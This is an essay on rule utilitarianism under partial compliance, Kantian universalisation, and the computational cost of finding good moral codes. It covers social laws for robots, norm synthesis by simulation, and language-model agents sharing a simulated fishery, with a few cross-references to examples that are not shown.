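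Suppose Karli asks to borrow Jan's van and promises to return it by Friday. The loan is worth 10 units in total. There is a 30% chance that something will make a late return better by 1 unit overall, and a separate 1% chance that a late return will prevent a loss of 100 units. Jan lends the van only if she is at least 80% sure of having it back by Friday.

| Code for borrowers | Chance of return by Friday | Does Jan lend? | Expected total |
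|---|---|---|---|
| Always return it on time | 100% | yes | 10 |
| Return it on time unless lateness prevents a disaster | 99% | yes | 11 |
| Return it on time unless lateness does more good | 69% | no | 0 |

The best code has an exception for disasters but none for small gains. This answers the objection that rule utilitarianism must either impose rigid rules or collapse into act utilitarianism, because the same calculation that justifies a rule also determines which exceptions to allow. Harsanyi expects the results to be fairly close to traditional morality, which allows people to break promises only when keeping them would cause excessive hardship.

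The calculation assumes that Jan knows the code. If she wrongly believed that Karli would always return the van on time, the third code would be best, with an expected total of 10 + 0.3 + 1 = 11.3. Harsanyi justifies the assumption by arguing that anyone can, in principle, work out the best code. Real people can't do that, but they can often learn from experience how borrowers behave, and if Karli were a program, Jan might be able to inspect its source code. This defense is weakest where agents can conceal their policies.

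Smart could also accept the whole table and still ask whether Karli should return the van on time this Friday. Jan has already lent it, and returning it late would do 1 unit more good. Suppose also that nobody would trust promises less as a result. The table shows that Karli's commitment to returning the van on time was useful. An act utilitarian designing a borrowing program would install the same commitment, because choosing a policy is also an act, and its effects include whether Jan lends the van. But the act utilitarian would still say that returning it on time this Friday is the wrong act, even though a good policy produced it.

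Harsanyi decides between the theories by asking which would make society better off. The benefit to society is a good reason to teach people rule utilitarianism, or to build it into machines, but it doesn't show that the theory is right about what Karli should do on Friday. To show that, a rule utilitarian needs a reason besides maximising welfare. Hooker, for example, defends his version mainly by arguing that it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, including the conviction that Karli should keep her promise.

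## When only some agents follow the rule

Harsanyi's formula for choosing a code has a term for people who will not follow the code, but in his voting example every supporter follows it. Few real codes get full compliance. A rule that would be best if everyone followed it can be a bad one to follow when some people don't.

### The ideal-world objection

Ten villages share a valley, and each spends 10 units a year on armed guards. If all ten disband their guards, nobody can raid anybody and the valley saves 100 units a year, so "keep no guards" is the best rule for everyone to follow. Suppose nine villages follow it, but the tenth keeps its guards and sends them to destroy 30 units of property in each undefended village. Together, the nine save 90 units on guards but lose 270 units of property.

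Derek Parfit called this the ideal-world objection. He used pacifism as his example and raised the objection against both Kant and rule utilitarians. Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, quotes his complaint that Kant's formula sometimes requires acts that, because other people are not acting the same way, "would make things go very badly, and for no good reason". In the valley, the maxim of keeping guards to gain the upper hand over one's neighbours has a practical contradiction, since nobody has the upper hand if everyone keeps guards. Under Kant's formula, a village that can't think of another maxim for keeping guards has to disarm.

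Adding an exception for self-defence doesn't help if we compare rules only at full compliance, as Podgorski (2018) explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*. "Keep no guards unless a neighbour attacks, and then defend yourself" scores the same as "keep no guards", because nobody attacks if everyone obeys. So does "keep no guards unless a neighbour attacks, and then kill everyone you can". One could break the tie by choosing the rule closest to conventional morality, but that helps only where conventional morality is sensible. In practice somebody always disobeys, so breaking the tie by whatever does the most good in each situation would turn the theory into act utilitarianism.

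### Nine boats out of ten

On the lake, ten identical fishers earn most when each catches 5.5 units. Suppose that m of them keep to a limit of c, and the other d ignore it and each maximise their own income. Each non-complier then catches

y = (110 − mc) / (d + 1)

A unit of fish also earns y, so the total income is y(110 − y), which is highest at y = 55.

| Fishers who obey | Limit | Each complier earns | Each non-complier earns | Total |
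|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 302.5 | – | 3,025 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 166 | 915 | 2,412 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3,025 | 3,025 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 76 | 189 | 1,323 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 336 | 1,681 |

When one of the ten fishers ignores a limit of 5.5, the total falls by about 613. A limit of zero restores the total, because the other nine then stay ashore and the one who ignores the limit catches 55, the same as all ten would have caught together under the 5.5 limit. If several fishers ignore the limit, they overfish the lake even when everyone else stays ashore, and zero is still the best limit.

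A program that set the limit by total welfare would therefore order nine boats to stay in harbour for the benefit of the one that ignores its orders. This rewards defection and gives the others a reason to defect too. A complier who becomes the second to defect raises her income from 166 to 484 under the limit of 5.5, and from 0 to 1,344 under the limit of zero. The calculation assumes 90% compliance, but the rule it produces makes that level hard to sustain. If all ten boats ignore the limit, the total is 1,000.

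### Choosing a rate

Let V(c, r) be the expected value of code c when a share r of people follow it. Rule utilitarians have proposed several ways to rank codes by this function. The last column applies each to the lake, counting only total income and leaving out the cost of teaching the rule.

| Version | The best code has | Limit on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | the highest V(c, 1) | 5.5 |
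| Brad Hooker | the highest V(c, 0.9) | 0 |
| Michael Ridge | the highest average of V(c, r) over all rates | about 2.5 |
| Holly Smith | the highest peak, at whatever rate suits that code | 5.5 and 0 tie |
| Derek Parfit | the highest V(c, r) at every rate | none |

Hooker's version strictly concerns acceptance. People who accept a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who do, but they don't always follow it. He sets the acceptance rate at 90% so that the best code must include provisions for people who don't cooperate.

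Ridge objects that 90% is arbitrary, since nothing important in morality should depend on choosing it over 89%, and that a society where only 60% accept the code needs guidance too. Podgorski adds that a rate doesn't determine which people disobey. If the code tells the wealthiest tenth to give away half their income and 90% of people accept it, the money is given away if the poorest tenth reject the code, but not if the wealthiest tenth do.

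Averaging over compliance rates avoids singling out one rate, but the resulting rule may not be the best one at any rate. A limit of about 2.5 does best on average over the eleven possible numbers of compliers, yet the best limit is 5.5 when all ten agents obey and zero when between one and nine do.

Smith (2010), in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, asks why anyone should care about acceptance rates that will not occur. She imagines a generation deciding what to teach its children. Harsher teaching wins more acceptance but is more burdensome, so each code has a rate beyond which the benefit of more converts doesn't justify the added burden. If one code does best at 75% acceptance, and does better there than its rival does at any acceptance rate, the teachers should choose it and aim for 75%. On the lake, the 5.5 rule yields 3,025 at full compliance, and the zero rule yields the same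 at 90%. The choice then depends on whether it is harder to win over the tenth fisher or to persuade the other nine to give up fishing.

Ridge claims in *Climb every mountain?* (2009) that his average avoids a fatal objection to Parfit's version. In the lake case, Parfit's version selects no limit, because no single limit is best at every rate.

### What the others do instead

Smith ultimately does not endorse her own proposal, partly because V(c, r) is undefined unless we specify what people who reject the code will do, and there are countless ways to reject a code.

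Smith's example has two agents, one who accepts the code and one who rejects it. Code 1 prescribes an act worth 100. Code 2 prescribes an act worth 90, which is also the self-interested act. The act that prevailing morality prescribes is worth 10. A person who visibly breaks the accepted code suffers disapproval, which subtracts 25, and guilt, which subtracts 5. One who does the right thing for the wrong reason suffers only the guilt. If the rejecter follows self-interest, code 1 is worth 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 and code 2 is worth 90 + 90 − 5 = 175. If the rejecter follows prevailing morality, code 1 is better, by 80 to 70. Smith sees no principled way to choose between the two assumptions.

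The same thing happens on the lake. If the tenth fisher always catches 10 out of habit, the best limit for the other nine is 5, not zero. The total is again 3,025, with 275 for each complier and 550 for him. A modeller with data on actual non-compliers can do better than stipulate their behaviour, but needs that data for every compliance rate the theory considers, including rates that have never occurred.

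### Rules with an "if" in them

Hooker and Ridge both seem to need conditional rules, which make an agent's duty depend on what others are doing. In the lake example, a reasonable rule would be "keep to 5.5 if at least seven others do, and otherwise catch 10". When all agents are selfish, each earns 100. Each complier earns 166 when nine agents keep to 5.5 and 121 when eight do, but only 98 when seven do.

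If all ten fishers follow this rule, they may all catch 5.5. They may also all catch 10, because then nobody sees seven others holding back. Everyone follows the rule in both cases, but the total is 3,025 in the first and 1,000 in the second, so we can't say what the rule is worth at full compliance.

Smith raises this problem with three factories on a river that stays healthy if no more than one of them discharges waste. The code tells a factory to discharge if both others do, to burn its waste if exactly one does, and to discharge if neither does. The factories satisfy the code if all three discharge, which ruins the river, but also if one discharges and two burn, which keeps it healthy. Replacing the code with "do the most good you can" doesn't help, for the reason Regan's two buttons illustrate. Smith considers this indeterminacy fatal to every version that uses such rules.

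That verdict is too strong for agents who meet repeatedly. Her rules depend on what others are doing at the same moment, which the agents cannot all observe before they choose. A rule can depend on last season's catch instead: "Begin at 5.5. If anyone exceeds the limit, catch 10 for the next four seasons, then return to 5.5." If everyone complies, everyone catches 5.5 every season, and the value is determinate.

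This rule also deters overfishing. A fisher who exceeds the limit gains about 613 in that season and then loses 202.5 in each season of punishment. Three seasons would take away 607.5, slightly less than he gained, while four take away 810. But this benefit appears only in a model where people respond to the rule. If the rule's evaluator assumes that one fisher will defect whatever happens, the punishment looks like pure waste, since it lowers the total to 1,000. The rule also requires accurate records, because one false report of overfishing makes the lake lose 8,100 units over four seasons.

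### Fines and fairness

A fine can be more precise. When everyone takes 5.5 units, an extra unit earns the fisher who takes it 49.5 and costs the other nine a total of 49.5. A fine of 49.5 for each unit over the limit removes the incentive to exceed it. If inspectors catch only half the offences, a fine of 99 has the same effect on a fisher who cares only about expected income. The fine itself costs the community nothing as long as the money stays in it, but the inspectors have to be paid.

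Those wages are enough to make a strict maximiser reject the fine when there is only one non-complier. A limit of zero already yields 3,025 without inspectors, so paying for any enforcement lowers the total. Any argument that the other nine should hire an inspector must therefore rest on something besides the total. With five non-compliers, a limit of zero yields only 1,681, and enforcement is worth up to 1,344 units a season.

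Hooker does count something else, because he gives some priority to the worst-off. On the lake with one non-complier, these are the nine who obey. If each unit of their income counts w times as much as a unit of his, the best limit is

c = 110(w − 1) / (9(2w − 1))

Any weight above 1 raises the limit above zero. A weight of 2 gives a limit of about 4.1, and a weight of 5.5 restores the original limit. Even if the non-complier's income counts for nothing, the best limit is about 6.1, and he still earns 756 while each of the others earns 168. Weights can keep the code from leaving him the whole lake, but they can't remove his advantage. Only a common limit of 10 removes it, and everyone then earns 100.

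Hooker also says his theory must not demand sacrifices for people who could follow the same rule but won't. This directly excludes the limit of zero. Smith suggests that Hooker would put the idea into a rule against burdensome contributions when too few others contribute to secure the public good. That works for a river with a threshold. The lake has no threshold, and when nine fishers obey, each one's restraint still does good. If one of them joined the non-complier, the total would fall from 2,412 to 1,936. Someone has to decide whether the tenth fisher's free ride is unfair enough to excuse one of the nine from restraint.

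### Worlds out of reach

Podgorski thinks all these revisions treat a symptom. In his view, the underlying problem is that the theory tells one person what to do by evaluating worlds that person can't bring about, not that full compliance is too ideal. He illustrates this with "utility landmines", devices that do enormous good or harm when some exact condition holds. Suppose one will do enormous good if everybody does a jumping jack at noon, and another will destroy the world if anybody does one while others abstain. Since some people will abstain, anyone who follows the rule "do a jumping jack at noon" will destroy the world, even though that rule is still the best at full compliance.

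Hooker's version fails if the good device is set to go off at exactly 90%. Ridge's fails if the device is set to go off at every rate above 80% and the actual rate is lower, because the benefits in the worlds above 80% far outweigh the disaster in the actual world. A theory could reject any rule that does badly in the agent's actual circumstances, but it would then face the collapse argument again, with an exception for exactly those circumstances.

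Nobody will meet such a device, but the 3,025 units available at full compliance have a similar, milder effect. They make 5.5 the recommended figure even for a fisher who knows that the tenth boat will never comply. Podgorski leaves room for judging an institution or practice in this way, provided the verdict isn't applied directly to individual acts. His objection therefore has less force against someone who programs nine boats at once, since she can bring about the pattern she evaluates as long as she predicts the tenth boat correctly.

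Perl (2021), in *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, tries to evaluate patterns of action without relying on unreal worlds. His "Patterned View" credits a rule with the good and bad that actually result from acts the rule classifies as right. The rules must be general, so they can't mention particular people. On a lake where nine fishers each catch 5.5 and a tenth catches 30.25, a limit of zero earns no credit because nobody abstains from fishing. A limit of 5.5 gets credit for what the nine achieve. If a rule permits the tenth fisher's catch, the 1,225 units that the others lose because of his excess count against it, and that loss is about twice what he gains.

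The view works less well where no good pattern exists yet. If all ten fishers catch 10, no one is holding back, so there is no restraint to credit to any rule. Perl's answer is a subordinate rule that it is right to choose a greater benefit over a lesser one. This leads to the same surrender that total welfare recommended: when the other nine each catch 10, a fisher should stay ashore, because he loses 100 and the others gain 900.

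Another objection involves a gremlin, adapted from one of Gideon Rosen's, that causes a disaster whenever someone rejects the morality of Caligula's aristocrats. Because these disasters actually happen, the Patterned View has to count that morality as correct. Perl replies that the objection assumes we can see how basic moral truths would vary with the facts, which rule consequentialists should already deny. This reply may protect the theory, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants to program an agent for unfamiliar circumstances.

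### Putting the neighbours into the maxim

A Kantian can answer the case of the villages by rewriting the maxim: "When a neighbour is armed and likely to raid, I will keep guards so that we are not robbed." If all villages in that position keep guards, their guards still protect them, so the maxim passes and the village does not have to disarm.

This departs from Kant less than it may appear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that philosophers must find and establish the fundamental principle of morality a priori, without relying on observation, because observation could not show that its demands are unconditional. The rewritten maxim leaves that principle unchanged and uses observation only to describe the circumstances. Many of the specific duties Kant derives in *The Metaphysics of Morals* also seem to rely on facts about human beings known from experience.

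The drawback is that the village's duty now depends on a forecast. If two villages each wrongly expect a raid, both may arm in good conscience, and each then has better evidence for its fear. They would also be following the maxim if neither expected a raid and neither armed. The universal-law test approves the maxim without favouring the peaceful outcome, so Smith's indeterminacy recurs. People can also use forecasts to tailor maxims in a new way, since a fisher who always expects others to exceed the limit never has to keep it.

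Podgorski's devices also pose a problem for Kant's universal law test. If ordinary facts decide whether universal adoption would defeat a maxim's purpose, the maxim of making lying promises would pass wherever a device pays everyone when all promises are false. But if a maxim fails only when universal adoption would defeat its purpose in every possible world, hardly any maxim fails.

Maxims with conditions that never arise in the imagined world are a further difficulty. Take the maxim "I will keep the peace unless a neighbour breaks it, and then burn every village but my own, to be safe". If everyone adopts it, nobody breaks the peace and everyone is safe, so it passes, just as the murderous version of the rule about guards tied for best. The Kantian can test the second half separately by assuming that an attack has happened. Every village then sets out to burn the others and none is safe,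 so that half fails. But this imagined world contains an attacker who does not follow the law, as Korsgaard's treatment of the murderer at the door contains a deceiver. The Kantian must then say how many such people there are and what they do, the same two questions the rule utilitarians could not settle.

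## Computing good rules and what it costs

A rule utilitarian can compare three catch limits by hand. Finding the best set of rules for a warehouse full of robots is harder, because there may be billions of candidate sets, and for each one the designer has to estimate what would happen if every robot followed it. Many of the methods for this come from research on coordination, which began with keeping robots from colliding.

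### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagined a building shared by about a hundred mobile robots programmed by different people. A single programmer could dictate every movement, but would have to revise the program whenever a robot joined or left. Robots with no common rules might have to negotiate at every step. A social law is a compromise between the two. It forbids some actions in some states, and each programmer plans freely within those limits, relying on the others to obey.

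A constraint is a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where the sentence φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints. The designer picks some "focal states", the states that a robot might need to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, a robot in the first has a legal plan that is certain to reach the second, whatever the other robots do within the law. Each added constraint makes the other robots more predictable but takes away one of the robot's own options.

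Suppose a corridor with a north lane and a south lane joins a storeroom to a workshop. Robots can't see whether a lane is clear, and two that meet head-on collide. Robots travelling the same way never collide. The focal states are the two rooms. A law can open or close each lane to robots leaving each room, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible laws. If both lanes are open to everyone, no plan is safe. If both are closed to everyone, robots can't collide, but they can't reach the other room either. Only two of the 16 laws, "keep left" and "keep right", are useful.

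A useful law can still be a poor one by utilitarian standards. Suppose a hundred loaded robots leave the storeroom each day and a hundred empty ones return. The north lane takes 1 minute. The south lane has a rough floor and takes a loaded robot 3 minutes and an empty one 2. Sending the loaded robots north and the empty ones south takes 100 + 200 = 300 minutes a day in total, and the reverse takes 300 + 100 = 400. Both laws satisfy the definition of a useful law, but a rule utilitarian who counts only travel time would choose the first.

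One can also choose the useful law with the fewest constraints. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) looked for such laws in *Minimal Social Laws*, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change. If the corridor had a third lane, 18 of the 64 possible laws would be useful, and the smallest would need two constraints: robots leaving the storeroom stay out of the south lane, and robots leaving the workshop stay out of the north lane. This law would leave the middle lane open to both, so a robot that later gets a camera could use it.

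Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote traffic laws by hand for robots on an n × n grid. One law sends every robot around a loop that covers the whole grid. It prevents collisions, but a trip to a nearby square can take on the order of n² steps. A better law sets up one-way streets on the grid and requires robots at a junction to give way to whichever arrived first. If the robots can detect their neighbours and are few compared with n, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n.

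They also proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A program can check a proposed law in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the number of states), but a method that always found one in polynomial time could also be used to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve that fast. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

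The proof constructs a society of robots from a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to choose truth values that make every statement in a list true, where a typical statement is "x or y or not-z". Each statement becomes a step on the robot's journey, with one action for each of the statement's three options. The action for x works only if the law forbids the action for not-x, and vice versa. A law that gets the robot through every step therefore contains a solution to the puzzle.

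Finding a useful law is easier in some societies. If an agent's state is made up of a few components, such as location and arm position, and only a fixed number of constraints affect each component, a program can find a useful law in polynomial time by listing the candidates. It can also do this if few transitions are possible from each state, the number of focal states is fixed, and every journey has a short plan that always passes through the same states. The problem becomes NP-complete again if there are many focal states, if plans are long, or if a plan's course depends on chance. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) gives the same NP-completeness result for finding norms from records of behaviour labelled by whether the system met its objective.

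All of this assumes that everyone obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational for them to follow. In the corridor, whoever owns the empty robots would gain from sending them along the north lane whenever it was quiet. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, account for this in their search. Norms that benefit the agents who follow them spread through a simulated population and the others die out, so a self-interested agent has reason to keep the norms that remain. They tested the method on simulated traffic.

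### Scoring rules by simulation

To find a good code and not just a workable one, a program needs a score. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score a set of norms N for a value v by simulating the society that follows them:

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state)]

The function f_v rates a state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to +1 (strongly promotes it), and E is the average over many simulated runs. The designer leaves numbers in the norms, such as a tax rate, unset, and a search program fills them in to maximize the score.

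Their example has 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is then divided among them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. Four norms govern the process, with twelve adjustable parameters in total: a tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, the share of the fund that each fifth receives, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%), and the fine.

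Montes and Sierra define two values. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1. Fairness is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. A third score is the product of the two, made negative if both are negative.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidate codes, blends the better ones to make new candidates, and repeats this for up to 500 generations. To score each candidate, the program runs the society of 200 agents 500 times, for ten steps each time. One score takes 500 × 10 × 200 = 1 million agent updates, and a full-length search takes up to 50 billion.

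| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes at all | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two values | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The search found norms that did well on the measure being scored but sometimes badly on others. Under the equality norms, wealth is almost even, but most evaders become the richest people in the society. The fairness norms push nearly all evaders into the poorest fifth, mainly by taxing the upper groups heavily (72% and 66%) and sending 42% of the fund to the middle fifth. The poorest fifth gets 2%. Honest people in that group stay poor too, but this does not lower the fairness score, which depends only on where the evaders end up.

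Montes and Sierra also measure how much each norm contributes, by averaging the improvement it makes over every possible order of introducing the four norms. A norm's contribution depends on the other norms in the code. Taxation accounts for 0.50 of the 0.61 by which the equality norms beat having no taxes, but in the code chosen for the combined score it contributes 0.00 on average, and the other three norms account for all of the improvement.

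A rule utilitarian could replace these scores with total wealth, but then the best tax rate would be 100% if there were no evaders, because money grows only while it is in the fund. Nobody in the model works less when taxes rise, and evaders keep evading however large the fine is. Montes and Sierra left such reactions out to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason.

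*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) uses evolutionary search to optimize for several values at once, and applies it to tax scenarios with two and five values.

A method that skips the simulation needs much less computation. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) starts with a list of candidate norms and how far each one supports each value. It encodes the choice among norms as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves, with constraints against selecting norms that conflict with or duplicate each other. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) uses a similar method for cases where the designer can rank the values but can't put numbers on them.

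Scoring norms separately saves computation, but the total can be wrong when norms interact. A program that adds up separate scores would let both the residents and the couriers cross the seeded lawn, because the scores add up to +15 when the actual result is −185. The designer could prevent this by declaring the two rules incompatible, but would have to know about the clash already, whereas a simulation would reveal it.

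Other methods create norms while the agents are running. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys several, including a mechanism called IRON that generalises its norms to keep the list short, and a framework that creates norms when agents request them. These methods handle a changing population better, but a norm created in response to a collision comes too late to prevent it.

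### How fast the number of codes grows

A deterministic code assigns one action to each situation an agent can observe. With *s* situations and *a* actions, there are *aˢ* possible codes, because each situation can be assigned any of the *a* actions. Ten situations and three actions give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 codes. If it takes one second to simulate a society under each code, testing them all takes about 16 hours. With twenty situations and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion codes, and testing them all takes about 110 years.

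An agent that observes ten yes-or-no facts can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and the number of possible codes then has 489 digits. Memory adds situations too. An agent with ten possible observations that remembers its previous observation has a hundred situations and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ codes. If codes allow probabilities, like the 4% rule for the lawn, there are infinitely many unless the designer rounds the probabilities.

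Universalisation gives every agent the same code, which greatly reduces the number of possibilities a programmer has to consider, quite apart from its moral appeal. If ten agents could each have a different code, the 59,049 possibilities for one agent would become 59,049¹⁰, which is again about 5 × 10⁴⁷. But agents that share a code and observe the same thing can't divide up the work, except by chance.

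A designer can instead list optional rules and search for the best combination. Twenty optional rules give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible codes. To learn how each code does when only some agents comply, the designer has to run every test once for each compliance rate. Testing ten rates makes the search ten times as long, compared with nine times for adding two situations with three possible actions each.

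The best code can be easy to find even when there are many to choose from. A single agent that always knows the state of its world and the probability of each action's outcomes can find its best policy in polynomial time by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. This works because the best action in one state doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in states it never reaches. Shared codes often lack this property. In the corridor, the right lane for a loaded robot depends on the lane the same code assigns to an empty one.

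### The price of an exact answer

How long an exact answer takes depends on what the moral theory requires the agent to work out. For a consequentialist agent, these tasks are hard in the worst case:

- **Choosing a combination of actions.** If the value of doing several things together can be anything at all, an agent with n possible actions has to check all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to be sure of the best.
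- **Predicting effects.** Calculating exact probabilities in a network of uncertain causes is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.
- **Planning with partial information.** The problem is harder still if the agent cannot see the whole state. For a team whose members each see something different, no method can always find the best joint plan in polynomial time, and this holds whatever the truth about NP-complete problems.

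Following rules can be easier. An agent with a fixed list of forbidden acts only needs to look up each act, which takes time proportional to the list's length. The difficulty returns when the rules become more general. If they contain enough "or" and "unless" clauses, deciding whether an agent can satisfy all of them is NP-complete. If a rule forbids launching any program that will ever cause some harm, no procedure can apply it correctly to every program, because Turing proved that no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever stop. Permission in Olson's logic is undecidable for a similar reason.

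These results assume that the agent must find the exact answer, that its method must work on every input, even the hardest, and that it runs on an ordinary computer. They also assume that someone has already turned the moral problem into numbers or formulas. The results about NP-hard problems further assume that no polynomial-time method for them exists, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. So the results rule out a machine that does the best thing in every situation one could describe to it, but not one that does very well with ten situations and three actions. People also seem to get by without exact answers.

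### Letting the agents propose the rules

Another way to shorten the search is to consider only the codes that somebody suggests. In *Dialogues on moral theories* by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), a moral theory is a set of rules with priorities for when they conflict. A function U gives each theory a total welfare and a separate value for each agent. A dialogue starts from an initial theory. The agents then propose alternatives, and a choice function selects one as the new current theory. This repeats until nobody proposes anything.

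The result depends on the standard behind the choice. Take the five skilled and five unskilled fishers again, and suppose they begin with no limits, so that a skilled fisher earns 313 and an unskilled one 42. The skilled fishers propose catches of 8 and 1, which would pay 440 and 55. The unskilled fishers propose 5.6 and 2.3, which would pay 355 and 110. Governatori and colleagues define three standards:

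- **Highest total welfare** selects the skilled fishers' proposal, by 2,475 to about 2,322.
- **Maximin**, which John Rawls defended, makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, so it selects the unskilled fishers' proposal.
- **Pareto optimality** rejects having no limits, since everyone does better under either proposal, but cannot decide between the two.

Governatori and colleagues note that computing the utility of every possible sub-theory by brute force is inefficient. A dialogue tests only what the agents propose, so it can miss a good theory that nobody thought of. If the skilled fishers had stayed silent, the group would have settled for a total about 150 units below the best one. The dialogue also needs the values in U, and an agent that must report its own value could gain by lying about it.

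A theory's utility can come from its rules, counting only those the agents use in an argument that survives all objections. A rule's value can vary between theories, so the courier rule can be worth +5 alone and much less in a theory that also lets the residents cross, but someone still has to work out those values.

Agents in a dialogue help choose their morality, but Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, was interested in agents that do not. A weakly ethical agent behaves in a way we would call ethical in a person, but its designer supplies the ethics. A strongly ethical agent reasons about ethics for itself. Bench-Capon thought that weakly ethical agents were feasible and needed immediately, while strongly ethical ones might be far off. A weakly ethical Kantian agent would follow rules it had not discovered itself, and it would not follow them out of respect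 for the moral law.

Bench-Capon's example comes from the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, an agent can work or play. In winter, an agent that played has no food and must ask one that worked, which can give away its surplus or feast on it. Playing is more pleasant for an agent considered alone, but if every agent plays, they all starve. Counting only pleasure might still favour a short and merry life, so he ranks basic needs such as food above pleasure and concludes that agents ought to work.

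The winter question shows what a designer has to decide in advance. There are only four codes (work or play, then give or feast), and simulating them at full compliance leaves "work and give" tied with "work and feast", because nobody asks for food if everyone works. The tie breaks only when somebody plays. Giving then saves a life, but as Bench-Capon observes, it also condones the choice to play, and a rule utilitarian has to consider how a general practice of giving would affect the society.

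The two kinds of agent also do their computation at different times. A designer of weakly ethical agents can take 16 hours to test 59,049 codes, because the agents then only look up the answer. An agent that repeated the search before every decision would be too slow to use in a corridor.

### Settling for less than the best

Most practical methods give up the guarantee of finding the best code. What they lose depends on the shortcut.

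Merging situations shrinks the search fastest. If a designer treats ten situations as five, the number of possible codes falls from 59,049 to 243. But the agents can no longer respond to differences that may matter. A walker who sees the exact count can follow "cross if fewer than ten have crossed", which is worth +10. If the counter shows only "fewer than five" or "five or more", the best deterministic rule is "cross if fewer than five have crossed", which is worth +5.

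Simulating a sample of possible runs, as Montes and Sierra do, avoids calculating exact probabilities but can miss rare disasters. When each of a hundred walkers crosses with a probability of 4%, the grass dies about once in 500 runs. In roughly a third of samples of 500 runs, it never dies, and the code then appears to be worth about 4 units instead of 3.6. Comparing thousands of codes makes this problem worse, because the search is more likely to select a code that was lucky in its sample. Retesting the best codes on a new, larger sample remedies this with little extra computation. Runs of a fixed length can also miss later disasters. For example, the score from a ten-step run would not reflect the harm from a tax code that ruined the society at the eleventh step.

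Improving a code one entry at a time is quick as well. With ten situations and three actions, only 20 codes differ from the current one in a single entry. But the search can get stuck. Suppose the corridor robots start with the worse law, under which loaded robots go south and empty ones go north, at 400 minutes a day. Moving only one group to the other lane causes collisions, so the search stops, although swapping both would save 100 minutes. Genetic algorithms change several entries at once, so they escape more often, but they aren't guaranteed to.

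Some problems have approximate methods that guarantee a result close to the best, for example at least 90% as good. Such a guarantee is very useful to a rule utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's allowance for freedom of choice, under which any strategy within V of the best is permissible. A program that could prove its moral code was within V of the best would not need to find the best one. A genetic algorithm can't prove this, so its designer knows that the code beat the others the program tried, but not how far it falls short of the best.

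## Language-model agents and the question of moral agency

An agent built on a language model can act without first searching through billions of codes. Its designer describes the situation in words and can add a sentence about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested such a sentence on simulated fishers, shepherds and factory owners, drawing on psychological research by Levine and colleagues.

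### Five copies on a lake

In the GovSim simulation, five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons; otherwise the run ends after twelve months. Each agent has instructions to maximise its own income over the long run. Two other scenarios, in which shepherds share a pasture and factories share a river, use the same arithmetic.

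Each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake without depleting it, or 120 tons in a year. In the typical failure, the agents emptied the lake in the first month and averaged 20 tons each. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, using models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Claude 3 and GPT families. Only five models lasted twelve months in any run. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of its runs.

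The universalisation prompt adds a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock will shrink next month if everyone catches more than F tons. The program fills in F, which is 10 when the lake is full. The table gives the average survival time in months, without the sentence and then with it.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
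| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

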